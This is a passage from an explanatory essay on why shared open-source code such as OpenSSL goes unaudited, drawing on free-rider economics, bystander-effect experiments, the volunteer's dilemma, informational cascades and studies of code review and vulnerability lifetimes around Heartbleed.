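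Anderson traces many security failures to this gap between the people who guard a system and those who suffer when it fails. In one of his examples, browsers in the 1990s used the same encryption that OpenSSL provides but left users to judge whether a website's certificate was genuine, which exposed them to fraud. A competing protocol would have made banks issue certificates to all their customers who shopped online, at a cost he considers prohibitive. Where security depends on the total effort of all users, Varian proposes fining whoever can reduce the risk at the lowest cost, by an amount equal to the other users' losses.

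Heartbleed also cost the websites money. The day after the disclosure, Matthew Green asked companies on Twitter how much they had spent recovering from it, and why they didn't fund OpenSSL to prevent a repeat. A company has to pay for its own recovery, but it can hope that others will pay for prevention.

Companies can also protect themselves in ways that make an audit less valuable to them. Grossklags and colleagues separate shared protection from what they call self-insurance, such as backups, which reduces a user's own loss whatever the other users do. In their model the expected loss is

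p·L·(1 − s)·(1 − H),

where p is the probability of an attack, L the possible loss, s the share of it that self-insurance removes and H the level of shared protection. As s rises, H matters less.

Suppose the $2 million firm, bearing all its own losses again, could avoid $1.6 million of them by spending $50,000 on monitoring and spare systems. It would gain $1.55 million, slightly more than the $1.5 million it would gain from the audit. After that, an audit would save it only another $400,000, less than the audit costs, so it doesn't buy one. The smaller firms then lose the $5 million in benefits they would have received from the audit.

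Backups are a poor substitute for an audit against a flaw like Heartbleed, because they cannot make a stolen password secret again. Contacts who give early warning of flaws may be a better substitute. Akamai, Cloudflare and Facebook added safeguards before Heartbleed was publicly announced, according to Dark Reading's *11 Heartbleed Facts*. A company that expects to hear about flaws early has less need to search for them itself, though it is unknown whether any of these three reasoned that way.

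Attackers have a different incentive because they can keep what their searches earn. Varian models a contest in which the chance of failure depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. If the defender has the lower ratio of cost to benefit, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter further attacks. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender has to make its full effort and the attacker keeps attacking. Free riding favours the attacker in this contest. In the original example, a thief who expects to make $600,000 from the library's flaws has reason to fund a $500,000 search, while none of the 1,000 firms will, even though they have $5 million at stake between them.

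By this reasoning, however, criminals should have found Heartbleed before Google did. Durumeric and colleagues found no sign of earlier attacks, but their records cover only a small part of the internet. If criminals did miss the bug for two years, free riding cannot explain why they missed it, and either the flaw was hard to notice or few people thought to look there.

### What companies pay for instead

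Open source is the obvious objection to this argument. Companies and individuals contribute a great deal of code that anyone may use for free, which the simple model does not predict.

*Quid Pro Code* (Boysel, 2022) examined 107,921 contributors to 2,287 popular projects on GitHub between 2008 and 2019. The work was very unevenly spread. Among people who contributed to a project in a given month, the median number of changes was three and the largest was 73,145. When a project's insiders did more, outsiders did less, as the free-rider model implies. But having more contributors also drew new people in, and Boysel estimates that such effects account for 56 percent of all contributions in the sample. In Varian's model, by contrast, other people's effort can only discourage one's own, except in the weakest-link case.

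The model therefore underestimates how much people will do unpaid. But these figures cover only changes to code, so they would miss an auditor who read a whole library and found nothing to change. A defender of the model could also reply that companies pay more readily for features, and for whatever helps sell their own products, than for inspection.

Users are more willing to pay for a new feature in open-source code than for an audit, though the feature is just as much a public good. This is probably because the benefits are spread differently. A chip maker might spend $500,000 on making a library run faster on its chips and earn $600,000 from the extra sales. It pays for the work even though every user of those chips gets the improvement free. A feature often has one user who wants it enough to pay the whole cost, while an audit is more likely to be worth a little to everybody. OpenSSL's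 contracts followed this pattern.

Support contracts work in another way that Olson described. He noticed that groups often pay for a collective good by tying it to a private benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation whose members can also join its outdoor activities. In a support contract, the private benefit is prompt help. An audit that will be published in full is harder to tie to such a benefit.

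Some companies do pay for inspection. Google employed Mehta, and Sharma describes a "vanguard" of companies and public bodies that support open source but cannot carry the burden alone. None of these sources compares company spending on features with spending on audits, so the reply relies mainly on the theory and OpenSSL's accounts.

Companies also neglect inspection for reasons other than free riding. Anderson's main example of neglected security is Windows, which belonged entirely to Microsoft. In the 1990s Microsoft was racing to make Windows the dominant platform and needed other firms to write programs for it. Security got in those programmers' way, and buyers had trouble telling a secure product from an insecure one, so Microsoft had little reason to spend money on security. In 2003, after security problems had annoyed enough customers, Bill Gates halted development until all the company's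 engineers had taken a secure coding course.

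## Why many able reviewers may each leave the work to others

Some people who could have found Heartbleed, such as the academics already studying OpenSSL, did not need anyone to pay for an audit. Diffusion of responsibility, an idea from experiments on emergencies, is a common explanation for why such people do not act. The experiments show that individuals hold back when others are present, but they are much weaker evidence that larger groups as a whole fail to act.

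### The seizure experiment

In 1964 a man stabbed Kitty Genovese to death in New York, and a newspaper reported that 38 neighbours had watched without helping, an account researchers have since questioned. Commentators blamed apathy and the coldness of city life. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, suspected that the number of witnesses was part of the cause. Each neighbour could see from the lit windows that others were watching, but not how they were responding.

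To test this, they put students at New York University in separate rooms and had them discuss the problems of college life over an intercom. Each student heard only recordings. In one, a young man mentioned early on that he was prone to seizures. When his turn came again, he began to stammer, asked for help, made choking sounds and fell silent. The intercom carried only one voice at a time, so the student could not find out how the others were reacting.

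Some students believed that only they could hear the seizure, and others believed that one or four other people could hear it too. The last column of the table is calculated from the helping rates.

| Other people thought to be listening | Students | Reported the seizure before the voice stopped | Average time to report | Chance that at least one listener would report it in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
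| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

Every student who expected no one else to help eventually reported the seizure, compared with 62 percent of those who thought four others were listening. Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands, and they often asked the experimenter whether the young man was all right, so they did not seem indifferent. Darley and Latané thought these students were still trying to decide whether to help.

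Students in the larger groups said afterwards that the other listeners had not affected what they did, but the helping rates suggest otherwise. If programmers are equally unaware of the effect, asking them why they never examined a library will not reveal whether they were leaving it to others.

Darley and Latané suggested that bystanders share the responsibility for helping and the blame for not helping. They added that a bystander who can't see the others may conclude that "somebody else must be doing something". Their experiment cannot separate the effect of this belief from that of a weaker sense of duty.

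### What happens to the victim

The young man needed only one person to fetch help. If five listeners each have a 31 percent chance of acting, and they decide independently, the chance that all five do nothing is 0.69⁵, or about 16 percent. So he has about an 84 percent chance of getting help, almost the same as with a single listener.

He would wait longer for help, though. Darley and Latané did this calculation for each moment of the seizure. After 45 seconds, a victim with one listener had about an even chance of having received help, while a victim with five had no chance. After the first minute, the chances were high in every case.

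Independence is a reasonable assumption for students in separate rooms, but it may not hold for programmers. If five reviewers all skip the same function because they find it tedious, having five is no better than having one. If all five always make the same choice, the chance that someone acts falls back to 31 percent.

Later research has confirmed the effect on individuals. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation (g = −0.35). The reduction was smaller in situations people perceived as dangerous, probably because they recognised them as emergencies sooner. It was also smaller when the bystanders knew one another.

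The results for groups are more encouraging. Stalder (2008), in *Revisiting the issue of safety in numbers*, corrected a small arithmetical error in a 1981 review by Latané and Steve Nida. The corrected figures for experiments where people could not communicate show that lone bystanders helped 82 percent of the time, and that at least one member of a group would help an estimated 89 percent of the time. The group figure was calculated with the same independence formula because the other bystanders were imaginary. Stalder also looked at three studies of requests for help by e-mail or online, two of which used real groups. As the number of recipients rose, each became less likely to help, but the sender became more likely to get help from someone.

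When bystanders could see or talk to one another, Stalder found no correlation between the size of the group and the victim's chance of getting help. Victims were still more likely to get help from a lone bystander than from a group, when all the groups were taken together. People who watch each other do nothing may conclude that nothing is wrong. Potential reviewers of open-source code mostly work apart and rarely see that others aren't reading it, so they are more like bystanders in separate rooms. For bystanders in that situation, Stalder concluded that diffusion of responsibility might be too weak to cancel out the advantage of having more people.

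*Would I Be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2019) examined security camera recordings of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from mild arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9 percent of them, but most bystanders did nothing. On average, about sixteen were present and fewer than four intervened. Each additional bystander raised the odds of an intervention by about 10 percent.

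These figures come from city centres with many bars, and Philpot and colleagues counted even a calming gesture as an intervention. They didn't compare people in crowds with people on their own, so each person may still have been less willing to help in a crowd. But if reviewers behaved like these bystanders, a library with more able readers would be more likely to get an audit, even if each reader were more reluctant to do one.

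### The volunteer's dilemma

Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, analysed a game in which one person can benefit everybody by making a sacrifice, and he linked its bad outcomes to the diffusion of responsibility that Darley and Latané had described. In ordinary free riding, a firm does better by not contributing, whatever the others do, but in Diekmann's game, anyone who expects the others to do nothing does better by acting.

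Suppose each of n people can carry out an audit at a cost c, and everyone gains b if at least one of them does it, with b greater than c. There are n equilibria in which exactly one person acts and the rest rely on that person. But Diekmann (1993) points out that people usually cannot reach one of these without coordination, since nothing in the game determines who should act. If everyone behaves alike, the remaining possibility is that each person acts with some probability.

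Let q be the probability that any one person does nothing. Someone who acts receives b − c for certain. Someone who does nothing still receives b, unless the other n − 1 people also do nothing, so the expected payoff is

b·(1 − qⁿ⁻¹).

People have no reason to prefer one choice to the other only if these payoffs are equal. That requires qⁿ⁻¹ = c/b, and therefore

q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)).

The audit does not take place if all n people do nothing, which has the probability

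qⁿ = (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

In the earlier example of two large firms, an audit cost $500,000 and was worth $2 million to each. The ratio c/b is 0.25, so each firm does nothing with probability 0.25, and there is a 6.25 percent chance that neither commissions the audit. Each firm gains $1.5 million on average, exactly what it would have gained by paying for the audit itself, so it does not benefit from the other firm's presence.

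Larger groups do worse:

| Cost as a share of each person's benefit (c/b) | Chance that nobody acts, 2 people | 10 people | A very large number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 46% | Almost 50% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 7.7% | Almost 10% |

In the second row, each person acts with a probability of 90 percent in a group of two but only 23 percent in a group of ten. The extra people made up for the drop in the seizure calculation, but they do not here, because everyone in the model counts on the others to help.

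However, the chance that nobody acts never exceeds c/b, because the exponent n/(n−1) is greater than one and raising a fraction to such a power makes it smaller. If an audit costs each potential volunteer 1 percent of what they would gain from it, the chance that it never happens stays below 1 percent, even among a million people. The volunteer's dilemma alone therefore cannot explain why people would neglect an audit that costs little and brings each of them large benefits.

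The benefit here is the volunteer's own, though. If a search would benefit users as a whole but would not be worth the effort for any one of them, nobody searches. The obstacle is then free riding, not uncertainty about who will volunteer.

Diekmann's players also choose only once, while Heartbleed was in released versions of OpenSSL for two years. If a group with a c/b of 0.5 chose afresh every month, the chance that all 24 months would pass without anyone acting would be less than one in 16 million. People don't start afresh each month, though, and someone who has left a job to others for a year may easily do so for another. An audit can also miss the flaw, as several audits of wu-ftpd did. Even so, long neglect needs some explanation beyond the one-off game.

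In laboratories, large groups do better than the formula predicts. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer’s Dilemma*, found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as the model implies. But larger groups ended up without a volunteer less often, the opposite of what the model implies. The researchers could explain this by assuming that people's choices are partly random. A little randomness matters in a large group because only one person needs to volunteer, for whatever reason. *Yes, I’ll do it* (2019) reports an experiment with groups of three to about a hundred, in which individual volunteering did not even fall steadily with group size.

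Some people also want to be the one who helps. In *Let Me, or Let George?*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) gave $10 to everyone in a group except one member. Anyone could pay a small sum to help that person, and only the first volunteer had to pay. Participants had thirty seconds to decide and could choose to volunteer at the first moment. That choice made sense only for someone who preferred paying to letting another person pay, and between 15 and 36 percent made it, depending on the cost and on whether the others would learn who had paid.

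If 15 percent of able reviewers were this eager, a group of ten would have an 80 percent chance of including at least one. Bergstrom and colleagues think that such people help explain the success of Linux, an operating system to which more than 12,000 programmers have contributed unpaid code. But an audit can take weeks, and in their experiment the share of eager volunteers under anonymous volunteering fell from 22 to 15 percent when the price rose from just $1 to $4. They also note that a few eager people are not enough when a task needs widespread participation. One enthusiast might find a single flaw in OpenSSL, but could hardly read all of it carefully.

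### Assigning reviewers at Meta and Mozilla

If diffusion of responsibility delays reviewers, naming one person should help. Meta tested this on its own programmers, who can ask either a particular colleague or a whole team to review a code change. Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, suspected that when a whole team was asked, each member thought someone else would probably do the review.

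An experiment at Meta randomly split 12,500 code authors into two equal groups. In one group, review requests to a team went out as before. In the other, Meta's software added a named reviewer to each such request, chosen at random from the three people its recommendation system ranked highest. Review time fell by 11.6 percent, counting the wait for a reviewer but not the time authors spent revising their work. Reviewers did not spend significantly less time looking at each change, so there was no sign that they were rushing. One developer worried that the named reviewers would neglect other work, but reviews that already had a named person did not become significantly slower.

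The random assignment makes this good evidence that adding the name caused the improvement, but why the name helped is less clear. The recommendation system favoured people who reviewed often and knew the author's work, so the person named was suited to the review as well as responsible for it. Some teams may have been slow because nobody knew who understood the code.

Evidence from Mozilla's Firefox browser seems to favour sending review requests to groups. In *Group versus Individual Review Requests*, Kucera, Feitosa and colleagues (2026) analysed 66,318 changes, about a third of which had gone to a group and most of the rest to individuals. They counted how many were later found to have caused a regression, an error that breaks something that used to work. After allowing for the size of the change, the author's experience and other factors, they found that the odds of a regression were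 30 percent lower for group requests. About a quarter of all changes caused a regression, and for a change with a 26 percent risk, odds 30 percent lower would mean a risk of about 20 percent.

Kucera and colleagues found almost no difference in speed between review requests sent to a group and those sent to a chosen reviewer. Group requests were about three and a half hours faster in their model, but the type of request accounted for only 0.04 percent of what the model explained. Group requests did not lead to more completed reviews either, with an average of 1.16 for both kinds. The researchers find it most plausible that group members choose what to review according to their knowledge, interest and free time, while an author who picks a reviewer may pick the wrong one.

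Mozilla did not assign these requests at random, so the difference may have another cause. For example, teams that rarely use group requests may work on code that breaks more easily. Kucera and colleagues checked several alternatives, including the code author's expertise and the amount of discussion, and none explained the result. They call the result an association, but they write in their abstract in the programme of ICSE (2026), a software engineering conference, that group reviews "improve review quality".

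The two results are compatible. Meta kept the team and added a named person, while the Mozilla study compared groups with individuals whom code authors had mostly chosen themselves. Naming a well-chosen person may get a review started sooner, and letting people choose their own work may produce a better review. On some Mozilla teams, a member who takes on a review deletes the group request, which avoids confusion about who will act and saves the others time. Many group requests block the change until someone approves it, which gives the author a reason to chase a reviewer.

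Neither study measured what an audit would find. Rigby and colleagues recorded how long reviews took but did not count the flaws that reviewers caught. Regressions are an incomplete measure of quality. Heartbleed, for example, arrived with a new feature and broke nothing that had worked before, so it would not have counted as a regression under Mozilla's definition.

The studies are also poor evidence about work that never gets done. Kucera and colleagues left out changes that nobody had reviewed or that the submitter had abandoned, though they found no link between the type of request and whether a change was completed. At Meta, a change needs at least one reviewer's approval before it can go into use. In both companies, somebody had submitted code and was waiting for an answer, whereas no one is waiting for an audit of a library that already works.

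### When there is no emergency to see

EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology* describes the steps that Latané and Darley thought a bystander must go through to help: notice the event, interpret it as an emergency, accept responsibility for acting, choose a way to help, and carry it out. Diffusion of responsibility affects the third step. In the seizure experiment, the students could hear the young man choking, and he had asked for help.

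People who could have discovered Heartbleed had no such signal, because affected servers kept working normally. Most of these people therefore never reached the first step, so their failure to report the bug isn't evidence that the presence of other users made them feel less responsible. A sole user would have seen nothing wrong either.

People can be slower to notice even a visible danger when others are present. A psychology textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, describes an experiment in which smoke entered a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Those working alone noticed it in about five seconds, but in groups of three, more than twenty seconds passed on average before anyone did. The smoke eventually grew too thick to miss, but a flaw in a library does not become more visible in this way, so someone has to decide to search for it.

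For reviewers, the closest equivalent to seeing an emergency is learning that nobody has audited a widely used program. Each person who knows this can feel responsible for arranging an audit or leave it to the others. Green and White's appeal for a TrueCrypt audit put potential donors in this position and also told them exactly what to do. A programmer who has never wondered whether OpenSSL had been audited is in a different position, because he does not know there is a job to leave to others.

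Finding a flaw also takes more skill than reporting a seizure. Darley and Latané distinguished direct intervention, such as rescuing a drowning swimmer, from fetching someone qualified, which anybody can do. In one version of their experiment, five students believed that the other listener was a premedical student who occasionally worked in a hospital's emergency wards, and all five still reported the seizure. Five people are too few to show that the presence of experts makes no difference, and the students needed no medical knowledge to report it.

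Few of OpenSSL's users could have audited it, and only those few should count toward the group size, n, in Diekmann's model. Each of them is more likely to act when n is small, unless they overestimate how many others could do the work.

Diffusion of responsibility can also explain at most part of what happened with the heartbeat code. Henson reviewed the change and missed the mistake, so at that stage not everyone had left the work to someone else. After the release, nobody is recorded as having the job of examining the code again, and diffusion could have played a part then. But it could affect only people who saw that a second examination was needed, and some people may have thought Henson's approval made one unnecessary.

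## Why heavy use is mistaken for evidence of checking

Few OpenSSL users probably knew that Henson had approved the heartbeat code, but they knew that many other people used the library. Programmers often treat wide use as a sign that someone has checked the code.

For *TrustSECO*, Jansen (2021) interviewed twelve software professionals about how they choose packages, the ready-made code they build into their own programs. Six named the number of users as a reason to trust a package, more than named any other reason. Only three mentioned the quality of the code. One interviewee said that a package with many users is "implicitly tested". Another would trust a package with 300,000 users over a week-old one with five, but admitted that the newer one might be better.

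Twelve interviews are too few to show how common this reasoning is, but relying on it is understandable. In *Journey to the Center of Software Supply Chain Attacks*, Ladisa, Ponta and colleagues (2023) point out that companies use too many packages to review them all rigorously, so they have to trust the community to notice flaws. In *Role of Free and Open Source Software in Computer and Internet Security*, Farooq-i-Azam (2016) generally favours open source but warns that everyone might assume someone has audited the code when no one has.

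At a US government meeting on software supply chains in July 2025, one participant said that no one is really looking at open-source code and reviewing it, according to *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026). Twelve people from six agencies attended, and the meeting's rules keep the speaker anonymous, so this is one unnamed official's opinion.

### The premises of the inference

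The popularity inference depends on four premises:

1. Many people use the code.
2. Some of them inspect it.
3. People who inspect it would find a serious flaw.
4. People who find one would report it.

If all four premises are true and nobody has reported a serious flaw, the code probably doesn't have one. The first premise is usually safe to assume, although package managers download code automatically, so a million downloads may represent far fewer people. A defender of the inference can also try to drop the second premise by arguing that using the code is a way of testing it.

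### What use can reveal

People who make this argument often quote the programmer Eric Raymond, who wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He called this Linus's Law, after Linus Torvalds, the creator of the Linux kernel. In *Release Early, Release Often*, part of *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, Raymond gives the fuller rule that with enough beta-testers and co-developers, someone will quickly pin down almost any problem, and the fix will be obvious to someone.

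Raymond meant people who ran each new version of Linux, hit problems and helped to work out the causes. As a commentary from Microsoft notes, the original rule doesn't refer to visual inspection. Raymond also phrased the rule as "Debugging is parallelizable", and debugging usually begins after a program has misbehaved. Torvalds objected that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands it, and considered finding it "the bigger challenge". Raymond accepted the correction but still thought both steps tend to happen quickly, because each additional user stresses the program in a different way.

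That is a good reason to expect users to find faults that ordinary use can trigger. Raymond argued that if the law were false, undiscovered bugs would have brought Linux down, yet Linux machines ran for months or even years without stopping. *Linus's Bystanders* counters with a complaint from 2006 that kernel developers were adding bugs faster than they fixed them. Raymond's evidence has a more basic weakness as evidence about security. A year without stopping shows that normal work doesn't crash a machine, but a server with the Heartbleed bug could also run for a year, because ordinary traffic never exposed the missing check.

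Bayes' rule shows how little users' silence proves about such a flaw. Let p be the probability that the code contains the flaw, and d the probability that somebody would have reported it by now if it were there. If nobody has reported it, the probability that the flaw exists becomes

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

Suppose that p starts at 20 percent, and consider three invented cases:

| What triggers the flaw | What has happened | Chance of a report if the flaw exists (d) | Probability of the flaw after no report |
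|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inputs | Two years of heavy use | 99% | 0.25% |
| Only malformed inputs | Two years of heavy use | 2% | 19.7% |
| Only malformed inputs | A competent audit | 70% | 7% |

Two years without complaints almost rule out the flaw that ordinary inputs trigger, but they barely change the probability of the one that only unusual inputs trigger. Ten times as many users would make little difference unless some of them sent such inputs. To learn about flaws like this, somebody has to look for them, so the defender still needs the second premise.

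### Whether anyone inspects the code

Most users download a program that somebody else has already built and never see its source code. In Coding Horror's *Given Enough Money, All Bugs Are Shallow*, the programmer Jeff Atwood separates "usage eyeballs" from "development eyeballs" and says that most people look only at the outside of a program. Jim Zemlin, the head of the Linux Foundation, gave a similar explanation for serious flaws recently found in open-source code. Internet News' *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security* (2015) quotes him as saying that "the eyeballs weren't really looking".

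Even if only a tiny share of users audit a library, a popular library will have many auditors, provided that users remain equally willing to audit it as it becomes more popular. If each user has a one in a thousand chance of auditing it, the chance that nobody does is 37 percent with 1,000 users, but less than 0.01 percent with 10,000. However, users may become less willing as the library becomes more popular, because they can see more people who might audit it or might already have done so.

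Suppose that each of n users audits the library with probability 1/n, independently of the rest. The chance that nobody audits it is

(1 − 1/n)ⁿ.

That comes to 34.9 percent for ten users and 36.8 percent for a thousand. It is still 36.8 percent for a million, because the expression approaches 1/e, where e is about 2.718. The expected number of audits is always one, since the growth in users exactly offsets the fall in each user's willingness to audit.

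If each user's chance of auditing a component fell faster than the number of users grew, popularity would make an audit less likely. For example, if each of a million users had a one in two million chance of auditing it, there would be a 61 percent chance that nobody did.

In Diekmann's volunteer's dilemma, each person's willingness to act falls roughly in proportion to 1/n once the group size, n, is large, though other rates are possible. If the effort of an audit would offset 37 percent of what each person gains from it, the chance that nobody in a large group does one is also about 37 percent. In most of the experiments on volunteering and helping, willingness fell more slowly, but the tasks took much less effort than an audit.

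Some indirect evidence comes from how often developers return to old code. *Timelines for In-Code Discovery of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities and Supply-Chain Attacks* (2018) covers more than a billion lines of open-source code and uses code changes as a stand-in for attention. For several of the programs, the estimated chance that developers would discover or accidentally remove a flaw was 20 percent or less, even over many releases. Much of that chance came in the first few versions after a new release, after which large parts of the code often went unedited.

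These estimates may be too low, because people can read code without changing it. But the most generous ones may be too high, because they count any change to a file as a discovery of the flaw in it. Henson changed the heartbeat code again in February 2012 without discovering its flaw.

### Whether inspectors would find a flaw and report it

The third premise is that the people who look are competent to find security flaws, but Coding Horror quotes the programmer Jeremy Zawodny saying that few open-source hackers are security experts. Experience seems to matter. In *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities*, Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues (2014) studied Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google Chrome is based. Files that more developers had reviewed were more often vulnerable, but files whose reviewers had experience fixing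 security flaws were less often vulnerable.

The fourth premise is more plausible for honest researchers, who can earn respect, and sometimes a reward, by reporting a flaw in well-known software. But Atwood worries that large rewards encourage people to keep a flaw secret for up to a year until they can collect. Someone who intends to use or sell a flaw won't report it at all. Developers may also know about a flaw for some time before the public does, and *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) looks for the causes of this delay. So a lack of public reports doesn't always mean that nobody has found a flaw.

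The absence of reports is weak evidence that a library has no flaw, even under fairly generous assumptions. Suppose that each of a million users has a one-in-a-million chance of auditing the library, and that each auditor has a 50 percent chance of noticing a particular flaw and an 80 percent chance of reporting it once noticed. If the flaw exists, each audit has a 40 percent chance of producing a report. Since the number of audits varies around an average of one, the chance of at least one report is about 33 percent. If the flaw initially had a 20 percent probability, the absence of reports lowers it to 14 percent. A single audit known to have taken place, with the same chances of noticing and reporting the flaw, would lower it to 13 percent if it produced no report.

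### How a million adoptions can rest on two checks

Many users do some checking before they adopt a library, but a million adoptions may not add up to a million small checks. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed why. When people choose one after another, and can see earlier choices but not the reasons for them, they may reach a point where it is sensible for each to ignore their own findings. The economists called this an informational cascade.

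Suppose that a library is equally likely to be sound or flawed. Each potential adopter does a quick check that gives the right answer 70 percent of the time, and sees what everyone before them decided. People whose evidence is evenly balanced follow their own check. In this example the library is flawed, but the first two checks happen to go wrong:

| Adopter | Own check | Earlier adoptions | Decision |
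|---|---|---|---|
| First | Good | None | Adopts |
| Second | Good | One | Adopts |
| Third | Bad | Two | Adopts, because two good results outweigh one bad one |
| Fourth | Bad | Three | Adopts, because the third adoption adds no information |

The third adopter is behaving sensibly, but she would have adopted the library whatever her own check showed, so her choice gives the fourth adopter no new information. The same is true of everyone after her. Even when the library has a million users, their choices reflect only two checks. Those two checks make the library 84 percent likely to be sound, whereas pooling a million results would have settled whether it was sound. With these numbers, a flawed library ends up in a cascade of adoption about 16 percent of the time.

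Cascades are also fragile. If somebody published one more check with a bad result, a newcomer whose own check was bad would have two results on each side. She would follow her own check and reject the library. A published audit can therefore change many people's choices, even if it contains much less evidence than a million adoptions seem to.

Real adopters know less than the people in this example, because download counts leave out anyone who looked at a package and decided against it. Their checks may also have little to do with security. Nine of Jansen's twelve interviewees said documentation mattered in choosing a package and six mentioned compatibility with their existing software, but only three mentioned security. One of the three, from a defence ministry, described a formal procedure in which staff isolate each new package and analyse it by hand and with automated tools. If the first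 two adopters only read the documentation, everyone in the cascade is relying on two opinions about it.

### Testing the "many eyes" claim

Studies have found more flaws in code that more developers have worked on. *Secure open source collaboration* (Meneely and Williams, 2009) examined this relationship in the Linux kernel in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4. Meneely's 2011 dissertation, *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, gives detailed figures for the 10,454 files that developers had changed in roughly sixteen months of work before the release. Of the files that at least nine developers had changed, 44.4 percent later turned out to be vulnerable, compared with 2.9 percent of the rest. He found the same tendency in the programming language PHP and in Wireshark, a network traffic analyser. *Linus's Law*, a pilot study of seven popular Java projects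 by Favato, Ishitani and colleagues, also found more flaws in files with more developers.

These results count against the idea that adding people makes code safer, but they don't show that the extra people caused the flaws. Vulnerable kernel files had gone through an average of 14.2 rounds of changes, compared with 4.0 for the others, and each change is a chance to make a mistake. Important files may also attract more security researchers, who find more of the flaws, which is why Meneely labelled the remaining files "neutral" rather than safe. Most importantly, he counted people who edited a file, while Raymond's "eyeballs" include testers and users who never edit anything.

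One of Meneely's findings is more favourable to Raymond. Files were more often vulnerable when separate groups of developers had worked on them without otherwise working together. Meneely took this as support for combining different perspectives.

*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) estimated how long 5,914 vulnerabilities in eleven open-source projects lasted, from the change that introduced each one to the change that fixed it. The average was about four years. It was about two years for Chromium and about seven for OpenSSL, so Heartbleed, which lasted a little over two years, was short-lived for an OpenSSL vulnerability.

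The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, so a flaw that has survived for ten years is no more likely to be discovered in the coming year than a new one. With an average lifetime of seven years, the chance is about 13 percent for either. Old code may still have fewer flaws than it once did, because people remove some every year.

*You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021) gives a median of 4.18 years for OpenSSL and two other encryption libraries, GnuTLS and Mozilla's NSS. *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), from the code-hosting company GitHub, puts the typical time before disclosure at 218 weeks, also just over four years. GitHub warns that its figure is probably too high, because it counts from the earliest version that might have contained the flaw. All these studies leave out undiscovered flaws, which biases their figures downward.

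Ordinary bugs seem to be found sooner. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, traced 125,183 Linux kernel bugs of all kinds and found that they lasted 2.1 years on average. A few very old bugs raise that average. The oldest, a flaw in networking code that let data overflow its allotted memory, lasted 20.7 years. Slashdot's *How Long Does It Take to Fix Linux Kernel Bugs?* gives a median of only 0.7 years, with 86.5 percent found within five years. This is roughly what one would expect if Raymond was right about most bugs but not the most obscure ones.

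The growth of open source has not obviously shortened these times. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (Akhavani, Ousat and Kharraz, 2025) analysed 31,267 vulnerability reports from 2017 to January 2025. The number of packages grew by about 25 percent a year, while the average lifespan of a vulnerability rose by 85 percent over the whole period (95 percent elsewhere in the paper). Akhavani and colleagues think this may be a sign of declining security. It could also mean that researchers have started finding older flaws, which would raise the average even if the code were getting safer.

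### Whether popular code attracts researchers

The best argument for treating popularity as evidence of checking is that security researchers choose their targets partly by popularity. Farooq-i-Azam expects many people to look for holes in the Linux kernel and few to examine an obscure text editor. Two teams found Heartbleed within two weeks of each other, and neither would have had much reason to study a library that nobody used. If popularity attracts researchers, a popular library is more likely to have had a real audit than an unpopular one of the same age and size. But popularity attracts attackers too, as Ladisa and colleagues note, so the popular library may need more auditing to be equally safe.

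Chromium and OpenSSL are both heavily used, yet vulnerabilities lasted more than three times as long in OpenSSL. Paying people to look for flaws may be part of the reason. Google turned its prize contest for Chrome flaws into a year-round programme, whereas OpenSSL's customers paid for other things. But Alexopoulos and colleagues found that how long vulnerabilities last closely tracks the overall age of a project's code, so Chromium's may be shorter-lived because its code is newer.

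The Linux kernel has attracted researchers for decades. Yet *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* reports that the number of publicly listed vulnerabilities fixed in each release rose from around 500 to nearly 2,000 by September 2026, and attributes the rise to AI models analysing the code. Some of these flaws may be minor or recent, but the number of users can't have quadrupled in that time, so the increase must come mainly from people searching harder with the help of these models.

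## Why changes and components are reviewed but whole systems are not

Programmers examine shared code every day, but mostly one change at a time. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that three-quarters of projects on GitHub required a review of every contribution. Auditing the finished system, including how its parts interact, is much more work, and few people have reason to start.

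### From inspections to changes

Formal code review began at IBM. In 1976, Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* described how a small team with fixed roles should inspect a completed design or piece of code. A moderator led the meeting, the inspectors worked through checklists, and the work did not proceed until someone had verified the corrections. Kamalı and colleagues report that in some cases these inspections caught up to 80 percent of errors before testing.

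But the meetings were slow, and later research found that people noticed most defects while working alone to prepare for them. Contributors to open-source projects such as Linux were spread around the world and could not meet, so they e-mailed one another patches, which are text files listing the lines to add and remove. After 2008, GitHub popularised the pull request, a web page where reviewers see and comment on the differences between the current version and a proposed one.

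*Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) analysed nine million reviewed changes at Google. The median change was 24 lines long and had one reviewer, and the median review took less than four hours. In a survey, all 44 respondents considered code review valuable, but only two said the comments on their latest change had found a bug.

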